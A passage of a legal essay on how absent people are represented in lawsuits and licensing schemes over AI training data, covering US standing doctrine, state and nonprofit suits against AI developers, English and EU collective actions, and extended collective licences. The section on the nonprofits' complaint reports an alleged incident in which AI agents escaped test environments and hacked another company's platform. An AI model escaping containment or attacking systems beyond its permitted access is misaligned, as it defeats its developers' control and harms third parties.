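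The 6,332 had also argued that they faced a risk that TransUnion would send out the false alerts later. Kavanaugh replied that an imminent risk can justify an order to stop the conduct but does not by itself justify damages, and he doubted that a risk could harm people who did not know about it. This makes it harder to represent absent people. Ignorance already made it hard for healthy Roundup users to decide whether to leave a settlement, and under *TransUnion* it can also mean that they have no claim to settle.

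Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the main dissent, joined by three liberal justices. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' association, he argued that courts had historically treated the violation of a person's private legal right as an injury in itself. He also pointed out that the ruling would only move such cases into state courts, which do not have to follow the federal rules on standing.

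The *TransUnion* majority left open whether every class member must prove an injury before a judge certifies the class, or only before the money is paid. In Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court adopts robust view of Article III standing limitations in TransUnion* (2021), lawyers who defend companies predicted that having to prove each member's harm would make large damages classes much harder to certify. The Court agreed to decide the question in *Labcorp v. Davis*, but dismissed the case in June 2025 without answering it.

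### Data that went in and never came out

Suppose a woman wrote about her divorce on a public forum, a developer included the posts in a training set, and the resulting model has never repeated them. In federal court, she would be in much the same position as the 6,332 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez, because a company holds information about her that nobody else has received from that company.

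Two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, lost on roughly this ground. They sued OpenAI in 2024 for removing authors' names and copyright notices from articles it used for training. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case that November, relying on *TransUnion*. The sites could not show that ChatGPT had published any of the altered articles, and she thought it unlikely to reproduce one. She wrote that their real complaint was that OpenAI had used their work without paying, which the law they sued under did not cover. In 2025 another judge of the same court, Jed Rakoff, let a similar claim by *The Intercept* go ahead because he thought it resembled copyright infringement.

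The result therefore depends on whether a judge can find a long-recognised injury that resembles the new one. Copyright owners can meet this test most easily, since unauthorised copying has always counted as an injury, and the writers in *Bartz* did not have to show that Claude had repeated a line of their books. The woman with the divorce also owns the copyright in her posts, but American law would require her to register it before suing, and she would not own the facts in them.

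A statute may help a plaintiff more if she sues in the right court. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), Illinois residents claimed that the company had violated state law by selling their biometric data, and they limited their class to people who had suffered no harm beyond the violation. A federal appeals court held that federal judges had no power to hear such a case and sent it back to an Illinois court, as the plaintiffs' lawyers had wanted. Other federal judges have been more generous, treating the creation of a face template without consent as an invasion of privacy in itself.

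Even if she could show an injury, she would need a remedy. A court could order the developer to delete her posts from its files, but that would not change the finished model. Compensation is easier to order, but she would have to put a price on a harm she cannot describe.

### Borrowing a member's injury

An organisation can sometimes sue over its members' injuries instead of its own. The test for when it can do so comes from *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977). North Carolina had banned the display of state quality grades on apple crates sold there, which deprived Washington's growers of the advantage of their own stricter grading system. The commission that promoted Washington apples sued to overturn the ban.

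The Supreme Court allowed the commission to sue because at least one grower could have sued alone, the interest at stake was germane to the commission's purpose, and neither the claim nor the remedy required individual growers to take part. The last condition usually rules out damages, because a court would need to know what each member had lost. Associations therefore mostly ask for orders that stop or change a practice.

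The commission was a state agency that growers had to fund, and it had no members in the usual sense. The Court treated the growers as members because they elected the commissioners, provided all the money, and in effect expressed their collective views through the commission. Very few organisations have that relationship with the people whose data is in a training set. A privacy group with 50,000 subscribers can base a claim on an injury to one of them, but the millions of people who have never heard of the group have given it no authority.

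American copyright law lets only the owner of a right sue for its infringement, so in 2014 a federal appeals court held that the Authors Guild could not sue over the mass scanning of its members' books. This helps explain why individual writers led the case against Anthropic.

*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) narrowed the federal route. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged decisions by the US drug regulator that made the abortion pill mifepristone easier to get. None of them prescribed the pill. They argued that their members might someday have to treat women with complications, against their consciences and at the expense of other patients. The Supreme Court unanimously found this too speculative and noted that federal law already protected doctors who refused to take part.

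The associations also claimed an injury of their own, because they had spent time and money on studies and petitions opposing the regulator. Kavanaugh answered that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something. In 1982 the Court had let a housing charity sue a landlord whose agents lied to Black renters, but Kavanaugh explained that those lies had directly disrupted the charity's counselling service. The Court left the *Hunt* test in place, although Thomas, writing only for himself, questioned whether an association should ever be able to rely on a member's injury.

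This ruling is a serious obstacle for a group worried about a future AI model. Its members' injuries lie in the future and depend on what other people do with the model, and its own research and advocacy do not give it standing. The plaintiffs had argued that someone must be able to challenge the regulator. The Court answered that if nobody has standing, the dispute belongs to the political process.

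### Elected lawyers

State attorneys general do not face the same difficulty. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Virginia apple growers had turned away Puerto Rican workers. Only several hundred jobs were at stake, but the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico sue because a government has an interest in the general health and welfare of its residents. Many state consumer laws go further and let the attorney general sue without identifying an injured resident. These suits require no class certification, and usually no notice or opt-out, because they mostly leave residents free to bring their own claims.

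Attorneys general have begun to use these powers against AI development. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and others, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though the timing does not show that the motion caused the pause.

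Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values.

Voters elect the attorney general in all nine of these states and can remove one who represents them badly, which absent class members cannot do to their lawyers. But an order restricting how OpenAI trains models would affect people outside Kansas, who cannot vote there. Elected attorneys general also tend to choose cases their voters already understand, and a chatbot that harms teenagers is easier to explain than a scraped photograph.

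### Four nonprofits against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, whose lawyers had won the Clearview appeal four months earlier.

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want two court orders. One would stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best system it had on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable ones.

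Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists only four organisations as plaintiffs, with no class of injured people, but they ask for protection for everybody. The complaint describes much wider harm than their own, opening with a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform, and going on to the companies' own warnings about "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet".

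Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public without having been harmed. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses, such as car repair shops, over trivial violations and collecting settlements. In November 2004, voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the unlawful practice. Public prosecutors, including the attorney general, are exempt from this requirement.

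An organisation must meet this requirement with its own losses, whereas under *Hunt* it could rely on its members' losses. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models.

In federal court, *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* would probably defeat that argument, but California's Supreme Court took a different view in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). It held that a doctors' association had lost money or property by spending 200 to 250 hours of staff time helping members respond to an insurer's policy on referrals. An organisation qualifies if it spends the resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, and if the spending is separate from the cost of preparing the lawsuit.

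The nonprofits will have to fit their spending within those limits. A children's safety group that moved staff from social media to chatbots has a fairly good case. A group founded to campaign about advanced AI may find it harder to say what work it was diverted from. The companies can also argue that the doctors' association was helping members with a policy that already affected them, whereas much of the harm in this complaint has not happened yet. The plaintiffs' best reply is to point to the cyberattacks, which have already happened.

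If one of the nonprofits has standing, it can ask for an order that protects the whole public without having a class certified. California's Supreme Court settled that in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017). Because there is no class, no judge has to examine whether these four groups represent the public well, and losing should not end anyone else's claims. Winning, however, would affect a great many people who did not choose the plaintiffs. One of them is a patient who hopes that a better model will find a treatment for her illness, and the companies are the only parties in court with a reason to mention her.

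The legal theory is ambitious too. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint challenges five practices as a public nuisance, including recursive self-improvement and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but the case for a freeze much weaker. That seems right, because a judge could accept every incident in the complaint and still prefer an order about testing and containment. No defendant had responded by 13 November, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

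### The same interest in England

For centuries, English courts have allowed one person to sue on behalf of others. Under the modern rule, a claimant may represent anyone who has the same interest in the claim. She does not need to notify them or get their consent, and the judgment normally binds them all.

Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, tested the limits of such claims in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). He alleged that Google had bypassed iPhone privacy settings for several months in 2011 and 2012 to track users for advertising. He sued on behalf of more than four million users in England and Wales and suggested damages of £750 each, which would have come to about £3 billion.

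Every user had to have the same interest, so Lloyd could not rely on anything that differed between them, such as how much they browsed or whether the tracking had upset them. He argued that each had lost control of personal data and deserved the same basic sum for that loss. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Lord Leggatt held that the data protection law then in force compensated people only for financial loss or distress, and that the court would also need to know what Google had done with each person's data. Without individual facts, Lloyd could not show that Google had done more than barely track any given user, which was not enough for compensation.

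Leggatt otherwise supported using the rule. Class members could have different interests as long as helping some did not hurt others, which is close to the American idea of adequate representation. He also suggested that Lloyd could have first asked for a declaration that Google had broken the law, which individual users could then have used to claim compensation. But investors were paying for the case in return for a share of the damages, and a declaration would have earned them nothing.

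Patients ran into the same difficulty in *Prismall v Google*. A London hospital trust had given DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million people for an app that detected kidney injury. Andrew Prismall sued on behalf of all of them for misuse of private information. The Court of Appeal rejected the case in December 2024 because not every patient was sure to have a claim. Some records contained very little, or included information the patient had already made public. Patients with sensitive diagnoses in their files therefore could not be represented in the same case as patients whose files recorded almost nothing.

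*Getty Images v Stability AI* failed at an earlier step. Getty sued the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion for using its pictures in training. Many belonged to outside photographers who had given Getty exclusive licences, and English law normally requires the owner and the exclusive licensee to sue together. Getty put forward one photographer's company, Thomas M Barwick Inc, to represent all of the roughly 50,000 owners.

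In January 2025 Justice Joanna Smith refused to allow the representative claim against Stability because nobody could determine who belonged to the class. Getty had defined the class as the owners of exclusively licensed works whose copyright Stability had infringed, but the trial was supposed to decide whether Stability had infringed any copyright. If Stability won, the class would have no members and the judgment would bind no photographer, whereas if it lost, the judgment would bind it in relation to all of them. The Works List in *Bartz* avoided this problem because membership did not depend on whether Anthropic had broken the law.

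The court used case management to let the case continue without the photographers, as a judge may do when the claimant is an exclusive licensee. The trial opened in June 2025 without the 50,000 as parties or as a represented class. Getty dropped its training claim before the trial ended because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and it lost most of its remaining claims that November. The photographers therefore lost little by having no representative.

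By contrast, an English tribunal, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, can let someone who is not a class member bring a competition claim for everyone who does not opt out, if it thinks that just and reasonable. In 2024 it allowed Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a legal academic, to represent about 45 million Facebook users in a claim that Meta abused its market power to take their data on unfair terms. The tribunal looked at her advisers, her funding and her plan for running the case.

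### Approved organisations in Europe

The European Union has extended that approach to consumer and data protection law generally. Article 80 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, lets people authorise a nonprofit to complain or sue on their behalf over data about them. The nonprofit must have public-interest aims and be active in data protection. This helps people who do not want to fight alone, but only if they know what has happened.

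Article 80 therefore also allows member states to let these organisations act without anyone's authorisation, though not to claim compensation. Germany lets consumer groups sue in this way. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice approved a suit by the German federation of consumer organisations against Meta, over how games on Facebook obtained users' data. The federation had to identify the kind of people concerned, but did not have to name any of them or show that anyone had been harmed. The British government decided in 2021 not to adopt this option, so people like Lloyd still had to meet the same-interest rule.

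The Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828) requires every member state to let approved bodies, called qualified entities, sue businesses over breaches of a long list of consumer laws, including the GDPR and now the EU's AI Act. A body that wants to sue in another member state must be a nonprofit with at least a year of public work for consumers. It must also be solvent, publish its sources of funding and be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the case. Its government must review its status at least every five years.

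A qualified entity that wants to stop a practice needs no mandate and does not have to prove any loss. When the entity seeks compensation, each country chooses whether consumers must join the case or are included unless they leave. Consumers living in another member state always have to join. The directive protects only consumers, so a professional photographer whose portfolio ended up in a training set would need another legal route.

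German organisations used these powers almost at once to challenge AI training. Meta announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, unless they objected. The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency order to prevent this. The court refused on 23 May. After a summary review, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest in using posts that anybody could already read, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that users had a real chance to object or make their posts private.

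SOMI, a Dutch foundation, then brought a claim in Schleswig, in northern Germany. The court rejected it in August because SOMI had waited too long to call the matter urgent. Neither ruling finally settled whether the training was lawful.

The consumer centre lost on the merits. Four days before the training began, judges considered Meta's decision at the request of a body that had suffered no harm itself and represented people who mostly did not know about the case. In an American federal court, a Facebook user could have argued that the imminent use of her posts would injure her, but she would then have had to persuade a judge that the harm was concrete. The German judges could go straight to whether Meta's plan was legal.

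### Sharing the injury or being trustworthy

| Route | Must the representative share the injury? | Who checks the representative? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal class action | Yes, and each member needs an injury to receive damages | The judge |
| US association suing for members | At least one member must have it | The members, if they can vote or leave |
| State attorney general | No | Voters, in most states |
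| Nonprofit under California's Unfair Competition Law | No, but it must have lost money or property itself | Nobody, beyond that loss |
| English same-interest claim | Yes | The judge, who can end the representation |
| English competition claim | No | The tribunal |
| EU qualified entity | No | The government that approves it |

The argument for requiring a representative to share the group's injury is that someone who has been hurt has a reason to fight and knows what the injury was like. Ramirez could tell a jury about being refused a car in front of his family. But his injury was much worse than that of people whose files had stayed in TransUnion's computers, so it showed little about theirs. The requirement also favours harms that people notice, because someone who does not know that an algorithm has ranked them last cannot volunteer as a plaintiff.

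California's compromise is the hardest to defend. Requiring a nonprofit to show that it lost money keeps out lawyers who have no client or cause, as voters wanted in 2004. But a court can't tell from the hours a charity's staff spent on chatbots whether the charity understands or cares about the people it hopes to protect.

Checking for trustworthiness makes more sense when the harm is hidden or has not happened yet, because then nobody has an injury to share. But an organisation could meet the European criteria on money, independence and record and still want something that most of the people it acts for do not. Nobody asked Instagram users whether they wanted Meta kept away from their posts, and some may have preferred a model that understood their language better. In such a case, an order to stop a practice does less damage than a bad settlement would, because users keep their individual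 claims, but those who disagreed with the consumer centre had no way to replace it.

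## Consent to future uses given by a representative

Facebook users kept whatever rights they had when the German consumer centre failed to stop Meta's training, but they could have lost some of them if a representative had given Meta permission on their behalf. American judges routinely let class representatives give up claims over past events. In 2008, representatives of authors and publishers asked a judge to let them also license Google's future uses of millions of books, including books whose owners nobody could find.

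### Google's plan for unclaimed books

In 2004 Google announced that it would copy books from several large research libraries. It scanned more than 12 million, gave the libraries digital copies, and let the public search the text and read short extracts called snippets. Millions of the books were still in copyright, and Google had not asked the copyright owners for permission. Authors and publishers sued in 2005. Google relied on fair use, an exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

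The two sides signed a settlement in October 2008 and revised it a year later, after hundreds of objections. Judge Denny Chin (2011) set out the revised terms, which ran to 166 pages, in *The Authors Guild et al. v. Google Inc*. The terms for past scanning were fairly ordinary. Google would provide at least $45 million and pay owners who filed claims $60 to $300 for each book it had already scanned.

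The rest covered future uses. Google could go on scanning, sell subscriptions to the whole collection, sell online access to single books and place advertisements on their pages. It would keep 10 per cent of the revenue for its costs and pay 70 per cent of the remainder to the owners, so a book's owners would receive $6.30 from a $10 sale. Google needed permission to display a book that was still on sale, but it could display and sell an out-of-print book without asking until the owner told it to stop.

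Many owners of out-of-print books would never have contacted Google, because authors had died, publishers had closed, and heirs did not know that they had inherited a copyright. Lawyers call a book an orphan work when nobody can find its owner. The settlement would have set up a registry, run by equal numbers of authors and publishers, to collect the money and look for owners. An "independent" Unclaimed Works Fiduciary would have made some decisions about unclaimed books, including their price. After five years, unclaimed money could help pay for the search, and after ten it could go to literary charities.

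The fiduciary would have started work after the authors, publishers and Google had agreed on the licence, too late to argue that unclaimed books should not be for sale at all. A future claims representative in a bankruptcy, by contrast, helps to negotiate the plan.

### Why the judge refused

Chin found much in the settlement's favour. Experienced lawyers had negotiated at arm's length, the money was reasonable given the risks of a trial, and the parties had sent 1.26 million individual notices in 36 languages. But most of the roughly 500 submissions he received were objections, and about 6,800 class members had opted out, a number he called "extremely high". That would be only 1.4 per cent of a class of 500,000, but it is still striking because the owner of a forgotten book has little reason to study a settlement about it.

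The settlement also went well beyond the lawsuit, although a release has to stay within the facts of the case. It would have given Google rights it could not have won at trial. The authors had sued over scanning and snippets, and Google's lawyer conceded that the company would not have tried to defend selling entire books.

The parties replied that many people in any class action say nothing and lose their claims anyway. Chin answered that those people give up compensation for something in the past, whereas silent authors would be granting Google a licence to use their work in future. This distinction is sound, even though a legal claim is also property. A judge can find out what a company did last year and estimate what a court would award for it, but nobody can do that for decades of future sales. The owner would also lose the power to refuse unless she learned of the deal and objected.

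One of the letters to Chin came from Margaret Jane Ross, whose grandfather had published his own memoir, *Dust and Snow*, in 1988. He died in the 1990s and left the copyright to his three daughters. Google would probably have failed to trace the publisher and treated the book as an orphan, although the family knew who owned it. Hope Ryden, a 79-year-old nature writer, feared that somebody would use her work to vilify the wild animals she had spent her life defending, and a share of the revenue would not have addressed that fear.

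Chin also doubted that the class representatives could speak for everyone in the class. Academic authors told him that they wanted as many people as possible to read their work, while the organisations behind the lawsuit wanted to maximise profits. The parties also had little incentive to find owners who never came forward, because an owner they found might leave the settlement, while an unclaimed book stayed available for Google to sell. Google would have had a near-monopoly over unclaimed books, since a rival that copied them would risk heavy damages.

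He concluded that Congress, rather than "private, self-interested parties", should decide who looks after orphan books and on what terms. Congress had considered bills on the subject in 2006 and 2008 and passed neither. France and Germany also objected to the settlement, which strengthened his view that a court should not make this decision.

One argument for the settlement was that owners could withdraw a book at any time, even years later, which class members can rarely do. Chin also acknowledged in a footnote that in 2002 a federal appeals court had approved a settlement based on a forward-looking business arrangement. He suggested that the parties include only owners who opted in, which would meet many of the objections. But that would have left out the orphan books, which were the main reason for wanting a class-wide licence.

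The publishers immediately said they were ready for a narrower deal (Los Angeles Times, *The rejected Google e-books settlement*, 2011), and they reached one with Google the next year. The authors continued their lawsuit and lost. Chin ruled in 2013 that the scanning and snippets were fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Ross's family kept control of the memoir, but authors who would have welcomed $60 and a share of sales got nothing from the case, and readers never got the library.

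### A release limited to the past

The *Bartz* settlement has no licence of this kind, and its release covers only past copying, not Anthropic's later conduct or anything its models produce. One objector, Story, complained that the release was "overly narrow" because Anthropic was paying only for its past conduct. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that "a narrow release benefits the Class".

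The Authors Guild, which led the case against Google and supported that settlement, now compares it unfavourably with the *Bartz* settlement. It points out that the *Bartz* payment per book is an order of magnitude more than the Google settlement's maximum, and that authors can seek any amount for what Anthropic does later.

The narrow release protects people who never read their letter. Such an author loses one claim, which the court could put a price on. If Anthropic copies her novel again in 2027, or a model reproduces a chapter, the settlement does not affect her right to sue.

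But she has only a right to sue afterwards. Nobody has to ask her before training, or even tell her. The value of that right depends on whether training counts as fair use. In June 2025 the judge then in charge of *Bartz* ruled that it did, although keeping a library of pirated books did not. If other courts agree, a developer can buy one copy of her novel and train on it without owing her anything more.

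No one bargained on her behalf about future training either, although some objectors had asked for licensing schemes. If class counsel had tried to include a licence, they would have had to explain why Chin's objections did not apply. Absent authors therefore avoided a bad licence, but those who would have wanted a good one could not get it through the case.

### How an extended collective licence works

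European countries have passed laws of the kind Chin wanted from Congress. An extended collective licence lets an organisation license the works of people who never joined it. Nordic countries have used such licences since the early 1960s, at first for broadcasting.

The process starts when willing owners, such as writers, authorise a collective management organisation to license their work, collect the fees and share them out. The organisation then agrees on terms with a user, such as a broadcaster or a school system. If the organisation represents enough writers, the law extends the agreement to works of the same type by writers who have not joined. The organisation announces this publicly, and those writers can withdraw their work or claim their share of the money. The user pays one fee and does not have to worry that an unknown writer will sue.

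Article 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), the EU's copyright directive, allows member states to use this system only in well-defined areas of use where asking each owner would be so burdensome that a deal is unlikely. The organisation must be sufficiently representative of the owners concerned, judged by how many have authorised it. All owners must receive equal treatment. Those who have not joined must be able to exclude their works "easily and effectively" at any time. Publicity must begin a reasonable time before the use does, but nobody has to inform owners individually.

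The European rule is weaker than the American one on notice but much stronger on representation. Three named plaintiffs can represent the owners of half a million books in a class action, while a European organisation needs mandates from a substantial part of the group. Equal treatment also protects outsiders, because members cannot sell outsiders' rights at a low price without accepting the same price for their own. Nobody in the Clearview negotiations was under that constraint when they gave people outside the four favoured states a single share.

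Article 8 of the directive covers something closer to Google's plan. Libraries and museums may get licences to put books that are no longer on sale online, but only for non-commercial purposes. The books must first be listed on a single public website for at least six months. Norway, which is outside the EU, has a similar scheme. Kopinor's *National Library* describes an extended licence that lets anyone with a Norwegian internet address read digitised Norwegian books published up to 2005, in return for payment to the copyright owners.

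### Licences for AI training

Article 4 of the same directive already lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner has reserved that right. European governments have generally treated AI training as a form of text and data mining, so if an owner does nothing, developers can train on their work without paying them.

Spain proposed the broadest alternative. On 19 November 2024 its government presented a draft decree on extended licences for training general-purpose AI models, as Bustamante reported in *Draft royal decree regulating the granting of extended collective licences* (2025). According to Wolters Kluwer's *A first look at the Spanish proposal to introduce ECL*, the government expected so many owners to reserve their rights under Article 4 that developers would run short of material, but it assumed that many of the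 same owners "would be willing and even wish to authorize such uses" under a licence. The draft would have included these owners in the licence unless they also opted out of it.

Writers, translators, illustrators and stage directors campaigned against the draft under the slogan "Not like this". They feared it would legalise what technology companies had already taken, and most of the audiovisual sector considered the opt-out inadequate. According to Bustamante's *Interruption of adoption of draft royal decree* (2025), the decree's only backer was SGAE, the Spanish society of authors and publishers. SGAE manages rights collectively, so it might have granted such licences itself. The culture minister suspended the decree on 29 January 2025, and the International Publishers Association's *Madrid withdraws the royal decree on AI licenses* attributes its withdrawal to a lack of consensus.

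Nothing has replaced it. *La regulación de la IA generativa se atasca en el Gobierno* (Qué!, 2026) reports that regulation of generative AI was still stuck in the government almost two years after that first attempt. For performers, Spain now plans the opposite of presumed consent. AI companies would need a contract and have to pay before using an artist's image or voice, according to García Higueras (2026) in *La IA solo podrá utilizar la imagen y la voz*.

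Denmark started smaller, with an extended licence run by the organisation Tekst & Node, which the culture ministry approved on 8 December 2025. Foged (2026), in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*, explains that it covers literary works in AI tools that schools, institutions and companies use internally. Finland has a comparable extension for staff who paste published text into their employer's AI tools, described in Kopiosto's *Frequently asked questions about the AI extension*. Neither licence covers training a model for the public.

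In December 2025, Norway's National Library signed an agreement with Kopinor, which acted for the members of 23 organisations of writers, publishers, journalists and artists. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library may train Norwegian language models on newspaper text more than a year old and share the models with the public. The library pays 45 million kroner a year, roughly $4.5 million. The agreement excludes photographs, magazines and models designed to provide news services. It will cover owners whom Kopinor does not represent only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor for the purpose, and it is unclear whether the office has done so. According to Kopinor's annual report, *Arsmelding 2025* (2026), the two sides have since agreed on terms for books.

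British organisations avoided the problem of absent owners by including only those who sign up. ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025) describes the planned licence as an opportunity for owners who cannot negotiate with AI companies themselves. Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme* reports that the first phase opened in March 2026 with an invitation to publishers to opt in. Publishers who have never heard of the scheme do not license their work through it and earn nothing from it.

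### The case for presuming consent

Supporters of extended licences do not all argue in the same way, but their case depends on four premises:

1. Asking every owner would cost so much that the use would not happen, or would happen without payment.
2. Most owners who cannot be found would agree if somebody asked them.
3. The fee is fair.
4. Owners who disagree can easily leave.

If all four hold, a licence that includes silent owners gives most of them something they would have chosen, and costs the others little.

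Presuming consent is harder to justify for next year's articles than for newspapers from 1950, because people publishing now are easier to ask. *The Third Option* (2026), an article about academic publishing, accepts that asking past authors for permission is expensive and that few may reply. For new papers, it proposes asking authors when a journal accepts their work. The journal is already writing to them then, so one more question adds almost no work.

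There is little evidence on whether missing owners would agree. The Spanish government's assumption is more plausible than its critics allowed, because an owner who refuses free use may still accept paid use. Foged reports that several Danish organisations advised their members to reserve their rights, which gives them something to license. But the European Writers' Council's *EWC supports its Spanish members against abusive AI training* cites a survey in which authors did not want to license their works for training. The council was campaigning against the decree, and people who answer such surveys may care more than most. Both accounts could be right if organisations want licensing income and many individual writers would rather stay out.

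Missing owners may also differ from either group. An heir who has forgotten a 1962 gardening manual has less to lose than a working novelist and might be glad of any payment. An organisation could learn non-members' views by searching hard for a random sample of them and asking. Unlike in *Eisen*, a sample would be enough here, because the aim is to learn what most people want. It would miss people who can't be traced even with effort, but it would be far better than an assumption.

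A majority in favour would not settle the matter. Suppose 70 per cent would accept and the fee is five dollars a work. Requiring consent would cost each of them five dollars, while a presumption of consent would override the other 30 per cent, some of whom object as strongly as Ryden did. The public's interest in the library or the model may outweigh those objections, but whether it does is a political decision, as Chin held, and the organisation collecting the fees should not make it alone.

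Equal treatment is a good reason to trust the fee only when owners want the same thing. A Norwegian publisher can use the finished models in its own business, and the agreement with the library exempts publishers from one of the restrictions in the models' licence unless they withdraw. A retired freelance journalist gets no benefit from either. Other businesses can use the models without paying, so the annual fee has to cover uses that nobody can count in advance. The journalist's share might be fair, but there is no ordinary market price to compare it with.

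Withdrawing a work is much harder after a model has been trained on it than it was under the Google plan. An author could have told Google to remove her book and expected it to be gone within 30 days. The Norwegian agreement lets owners withdraw at any time, but only "with effect for future training". Even ending the whole agreement would not affect models that the library has already trained and shared. An owner who first hears of the scheme in 2028 can keep her articles out of the 2029 model, but she can't remove them from the model trained in 2026.

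Defenders can reply that the licence covered an act of copying that has ended, and that she was paid for it. That answers a complaint about money, but it is less convincing as a reading of Article 12, which requires owners to be able to exclude their works "effectively" at any time. In practice, owners can keep their works completely out of a model only by excluding them before training starts, when the fewest people know about it. Publicity therefore matters more for training than for an online library, and six months' notice on a public website, as Article 8 requires for old books, would be a sensible minimum.

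### When the work is about somebody else

The argument is much weaker for personal data. Writers have unions and collecting societies, but no organisation holds mandates from a substantial share of the people who appear in photographs, forum posts or news reports, so none could meet the test of representativeness for them.

People named in the articles usually do not want money either. For example, a local newspaper might have named a man in 2009 when he was on trial for theft, and he was later acquitted. The newspaper and its journalists may have rights in the article and a share of the library's fee. He has neither, and a few kroner would not help him if a model linked his name to the theft. The Norwegian agreement leaves data protection largely to separate rules, but it allows rightsholders to list articles for removal from the training collection because of privacy or defamation. The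 library must act on the list every three months. The man would have to persuade the newspaper to list the article, or rely on his own right to object under data protection law.

Money matters more when a person earns a living from her likeness. A voice actor sells recordings of her voice, so payment might satisfy her, though she may still refuse some uses whatever the fee. She can usually be found through an agent or a union, and asking her takes little effort, so Spain's plan to require a contract suits her better than any presumption about what she would have said.

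## Data protection law's substitutes for telling each person

The acquitted man in the old Norwegian newspaper has never dealt with the library that trains models on the article about him. European data protection law starts from the idea that whoever holds his data should tell him so. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that gets personal data from someone other than the data subject (the living person the data is about) must tell that person who it is, why it wants the data, where the data came from and what rights they have, normally within a month.

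This duty does not apply if informing people is impossible or would take a disproportionate effort. Legislators wrote the exemption mainly for archives, research and statistics, but did not limit it to these. According to the regulation's preamble, organisations should consider how many people are involved, how old the data is and what safeguards are in place. An organisation that relies on the exemption must still protect people's rights and must at least publish the information, for which a page on its own website can be enough.

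A Polish case tested whether cost could excuse a company from notifying people individually. Bisnode, which sells business information, had copied details of more than six million people, many of them sole traders, from public registers. It emailed the roughly 90,000 people whose email addresses it had, put a notice on its website for the rest, and argued that letters would cost too much. Poland's regulator fined it about €220,000 in 2019 for not informing the others directly, since it had their postal addresses or phone numbers. A Warsaw court later agreed that Bisnode had to inform those still in business, but set aside the fine. More than 12,000 of the people who received the email, about 13 per cent, objected. At the same rate, some 800,000 of the others would have objected if they had been told, although people with an email address on file may not be typical.

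American courts require the best notice practicable, while the European exemption applies when notifying people would take disproportionate effort. In principle, cost therefore matters more in Europe, since Eisen had to pay for individual letters however little he stood to gain. In practice, both rules depend heavily on whether the company already has people's addresses, because the GDPR does not require it to identify people merely to comply.

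The bigger difference is that an American judge approves a notice plan before class members lose any legal claims, whereas a European company decides for itself that the exemption applies, and a regulator may or may not check later. The European fallback is also weaker, because a web page doesn't have to reach a minimum number of people, while Clearview had to buy advertising. One advantage of the European system is that someone who misses the page keeps her legal claims and can complain when she finds out, but by then the developer may have finished training on her data.

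### Weighing the interests of people who are not there

An organisation also needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of six. A developer that scrapes millions of web pages cannot ask everyone who appears on them, so it usually relies on its "legitimate interests", which requires nobody's agreement. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up mainly of the national regulators, applied this test to AI models in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It has three steps:

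1. The company must be pursuing a lawful interest that it can state precisely and that is not speculative. Building a chatbot can qualify.
2. Using the personal data must be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

For the woman who wrote about her divorce on a public forum, the third step requires the developer to consider what training on her posts could do to her and whether she could reasonably have expected it. According to the EDPB, one relevant factor is whether she knows that information about her is online. A line in the developer's privacy policy does not by itself mean she should have expected the training.

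The developer has to present the person's case as well as its own, then decide which is stronger. A court would not let a class representative with that conflict of interest bind anyone. Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the developer must record its reasoning and prove that it was right if a regulator or court asks, but this constrains the developer only when one of them does ask.

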